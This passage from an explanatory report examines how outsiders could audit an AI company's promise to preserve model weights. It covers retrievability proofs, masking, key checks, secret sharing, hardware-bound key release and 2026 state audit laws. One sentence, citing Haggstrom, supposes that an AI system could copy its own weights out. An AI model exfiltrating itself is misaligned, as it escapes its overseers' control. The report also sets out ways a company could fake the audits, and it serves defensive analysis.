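If the company skipped the encryption, each audit would give the auditor 0.82 MB of the file. Monthly audits for 30 years would reveal about 300 MB, or 0.03% of the checkpoint. The leak becomes serious when audits are automatic and anyone can request one. At one audit per second, a client who saved the answers would have enough blocks to rebuild the file after about 33 days. Collecting about 19,000 Sable proofs exposes a model in the same way.

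Short answers also leak information about the weights, because each one gives the auditor an equation about them. For the matrix audit of a one-terabyte file, about 378,000 answers are enough to recover the whole file.

Encrypting the file before coding it solves the problem for an archive, because the auditor sees only encrypted blocks. The file's size still reveals roughly how many weights the model has. At 16 bits per weight, one terabyte holds about 500 billion weights, so a company that keeps this number secret should pad the file before encrypting it.

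If a copy in daily use has to stay unencrypted, the company can mask its answers by adding a random number to each one. In the tag example with p = 101 and α = 17, the unmasked answer for blocks 2 and 4 was μ = 31 and σ = 84. Suppose the preparing machine stored a random block, 50, at position 5. With f_k(5) = 9, its tag is 9 + 17 · 50 = 859, or 51 modulo 101. The company adds this block and its tag to the answer and sends μ = 81 and σ = 34. The verifier computes 17 · 81 + 3 · 64 + 10 · 88 + 9 = 2,458, which is also 34 modulo 101, so the company passes.

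The auditor learns nothing about the weights from the 81, because a true sum of 20 with a mask of 61 would give the same answer. This holds only if the auditor never sees the mask and the prover uses it once. If two answers share a mask, subtracting one from the other removes it. With 4,096-byte blocks, masks for a daily audit over 30 years take about 45 MB.

### What has to be true besides the sample

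The audit shows that the company still has whatever it committed to at the start, which may not be the model. An encrypted terabyte of zeros looks exactly like an encrypted model, and a company could delete it and regenerate it from the 32-byte key within the three days. The auditor therefore has to test the model on the isolated machine before it is encrypted, ideally while the public can still use it. The auditor gives the same prompts to the machine and the public service and compares the answers, allowing for rounding and for randomness in how models choose words. If the model is already retired, the auditor would have to rely on prompts and answers that users saved while it was available. The machine must also run the erasure code itself, because a company that filled the check blocks with random bytes would pass the same audits but could not repair the file.

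If the auditor loses the 32-byte root and asks the company for it, the company can supply the root of any file. Publishing the root in several places, including a log that independent witnesses co-sign, prevents this and reveals nothing about the weights. The auditor also needs a root for every model the promise covers. Outsiders can list the released models, but they can't know which others the company used significantly internally, so they wouldn't notice if one of those were missing.

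The audit proves almost nothing if the company can predict the 200 positions. The random number that selects them can come from drand, a public service, but the elliptic curve drand relies on may no longer be safe. For added protection, the auditor can publish the hashes of a series of secret numbers at the start and reveal one number each day. The challenge is the hash of that number combined with drand's. The company would then need to break drand and also get the auditor's secret to predict the challenge.

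Encryption hides the weights from the auditor, but if the company loses the key, it loses the weights too. The encrypted file can still pass every audit. Shah and colleagues, who proposed checking encrypted files in this way in 2007, therefore have the auditor also check that the storage provider still holds the key. *Privacy-Preserving Audit and Extraction of Digital Contents* (Shah, Swaminathan and Baker, 2008) describes protocols that let an outside auditor regularly verify stored data, and help return it to the customer, without learning what it contains.

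An auditor can check that a company has a key, without seeing the key, by using powers modulo a prime. Suppose the key is 7 and the auditor holds 2^7 modulo 101, which is 27. The auditor picks a random number, 5, and sends 2^5 = 32. The company raises 32 to its key modulo 101 and returns 39. The auditor raises 27 to the fifth power modulo 101 and also gets 39. With numbers of realistic size, working out the key from the value the auditor holds means computing a discrete logarithm, which nobody is known to be able to do. Anyone who could, perhaps with a quantum computer, would have the key to the weights.

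A list of hashes is safer. During the preparation, the isolated machine hashes the key together with each of 400 random numbers and gives the auditor the numbers and the results. At each audit, the auditor reveals one number and the company returns the matching hash. The list takes 26 KB and lasts 33 years with monthly audits. *Proof-of-Retention* (MacMillan and Krishnan, 2026) proposes the same kind of check for organisations that share data and must keep records of it, though the system has not been built or tested.

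A key check doesn't show that a backup of the key exists. The company can make one by splitting the key into shares, using the same mathematics as an erasure code. To hide the number 12, it can take the line 12 + 7x and give three people the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 19, 26 and 33. Any two of them can recover the line, and so the 12. One share alone reveals nothing if the arithmetic is done modulo a prime. Splitting the key would also help answer the criticism that the promise ends with the company. An outside archive could hold a second copy of the coded file, which the auditor checks against the same root, and trustees could hold the shares. If the company closed, the trustees could restore the model, though enough of them could also steal it by conspiring with somebody at the archive.

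Running a model's weights requires its tokenizer, its code, particular versions of other programs, and compatible hardware. If any of these disappears, the model can be unusable even though every byte of the weights is intact. The archive should therefore include the software, along with test prompts and their recorded answers. In the comments under the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader suggested restarting old models from time to time. A difficulty raised there is that installing everything a model depends on may cost more than the computing.

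Restarting the model once a year would be a good addition to the audit. A restart tests the key, the software and the weights together, and it reads the whole file, so hashing the blocks as they load would reveal even one altered block. Twelve GPUs with 96 GB of memory each would cost about $30 an hour at the rental price in Solberg's tests of Sable, about $2.50 an hour per GPU. Engineers' time would be the larger expense, and it would grow as the original hardware went out of use.

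**The auditor.** Banerjee, Nikam and colleagues (2019), in *Cumulus*, point out that existing proofs of retrievability assume the data owner and outside auditor are honest. An auditor who depends on the company for income could warn it of the next challenge, excuse a late answer or certify the wrong file. Publishing each challenge and answer removes much of this risk, because anyone with the root can repeat the check. The published blocks are encrypted, and a year's worth is only about 10 MB, too little to help a company that wanted to delete its own copy. The public still has to trust the auditor's account of the day the isolated machine prepared the file, so it makes sense to have two auditors from different firms present.

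### Stolen copies and deleted files

A company could pass all of these checks even if a thief had copied and sold its model, because its answers would be the same however many copies existed.

Deletion is no easier to confirm. A prover that has a file can always act as if it doesn't, by sending nothing or garbage. An audit can therefore provide evidence that the company has the file, but not that it has no copy. If a court ordered Anthropic to delete a model, which is the exception the company allows for, no audit of this kind could show that it had complied.

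Some people would want certain weights deleted. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a company that discovers after release that its model can help build biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, since an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that in that case the company should break its promise to preserve the weights and, if the case is plausible enough, should never have made it. A reader replied that the company could keep the weights offline for a limited time, at a high-security site where researchers could study them.

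The audit works for an offline archive because a person can carry the list of 200 positions in and one megabyte of answers out. Each position has only one correct answer, so a guard who has the root can confirm that the outgoing file contains nothing else.

Preventing theft is a separate job. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls that a company could put in place within six to twelve months to protect against 31 kinds of attack by organised criminals and insiders.

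Controls on the decryption key can limit where people use the weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside protected hardware, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It was designed for developers who place a confidential model on a customer's machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how a machine gets the key:

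1. The protected program asks a key broker, a service that holds the key, for a challenge that works only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the policy requires it, produces a signed report that covers the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates, and whether the report is fresh.
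4. If everything matches the conditions the developer signed, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that program can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The program must also renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, the standard requires it to stop serving the model and wipe the key, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique of OPAQUE.

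An archive could use the same mechanism. If the broker recorded every key release in an append-only log, an auditor could see which programs had received the key through the broker. Destroying the key would then come close to deleting the model, as long as every copy of the weights was encrypted under it. The auditor would still have to trust the company about copies made before the encryption, such as those on the training machines.

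Siddique acknowledges that the measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so an approved program with an export function can still export the weights. Pogorelec adds that the broker can't tell a genuine report from one an attacker signed with a key extracted from the hardware. Physical attacks that extract such keys are well documented. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration's 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptography.

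### Audit laws in California and Illinois

Two US states passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and neither appears to require a check of stored weights. California's governor signed AB 1405 and a companion law, SB 813, on 9 September. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign staff who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous twelve months.

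From 2029, only registered auditors may perform audits covered by the law, but the law doesn't require any developer to have one. It covers audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of a voluntary promise to keep old weights would probably fall outside it. The ten-year rule is still a sensible model for a custody audit. The roots, challenges and answers from ten years of monthly audits would take up about 120 MB.

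Illinois went further in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. From 2028, the largest developers must have an independent auditor check every year that they follow their own published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, National Law Review reports. The frameworks must cover cybersecurity to protect model weights from theft, but the reported requirements include no duty to keep the weights of retired models or prove that they still exist. If a developer wrote its preservation promise into its framework, the yearly audit would presumably cover it.
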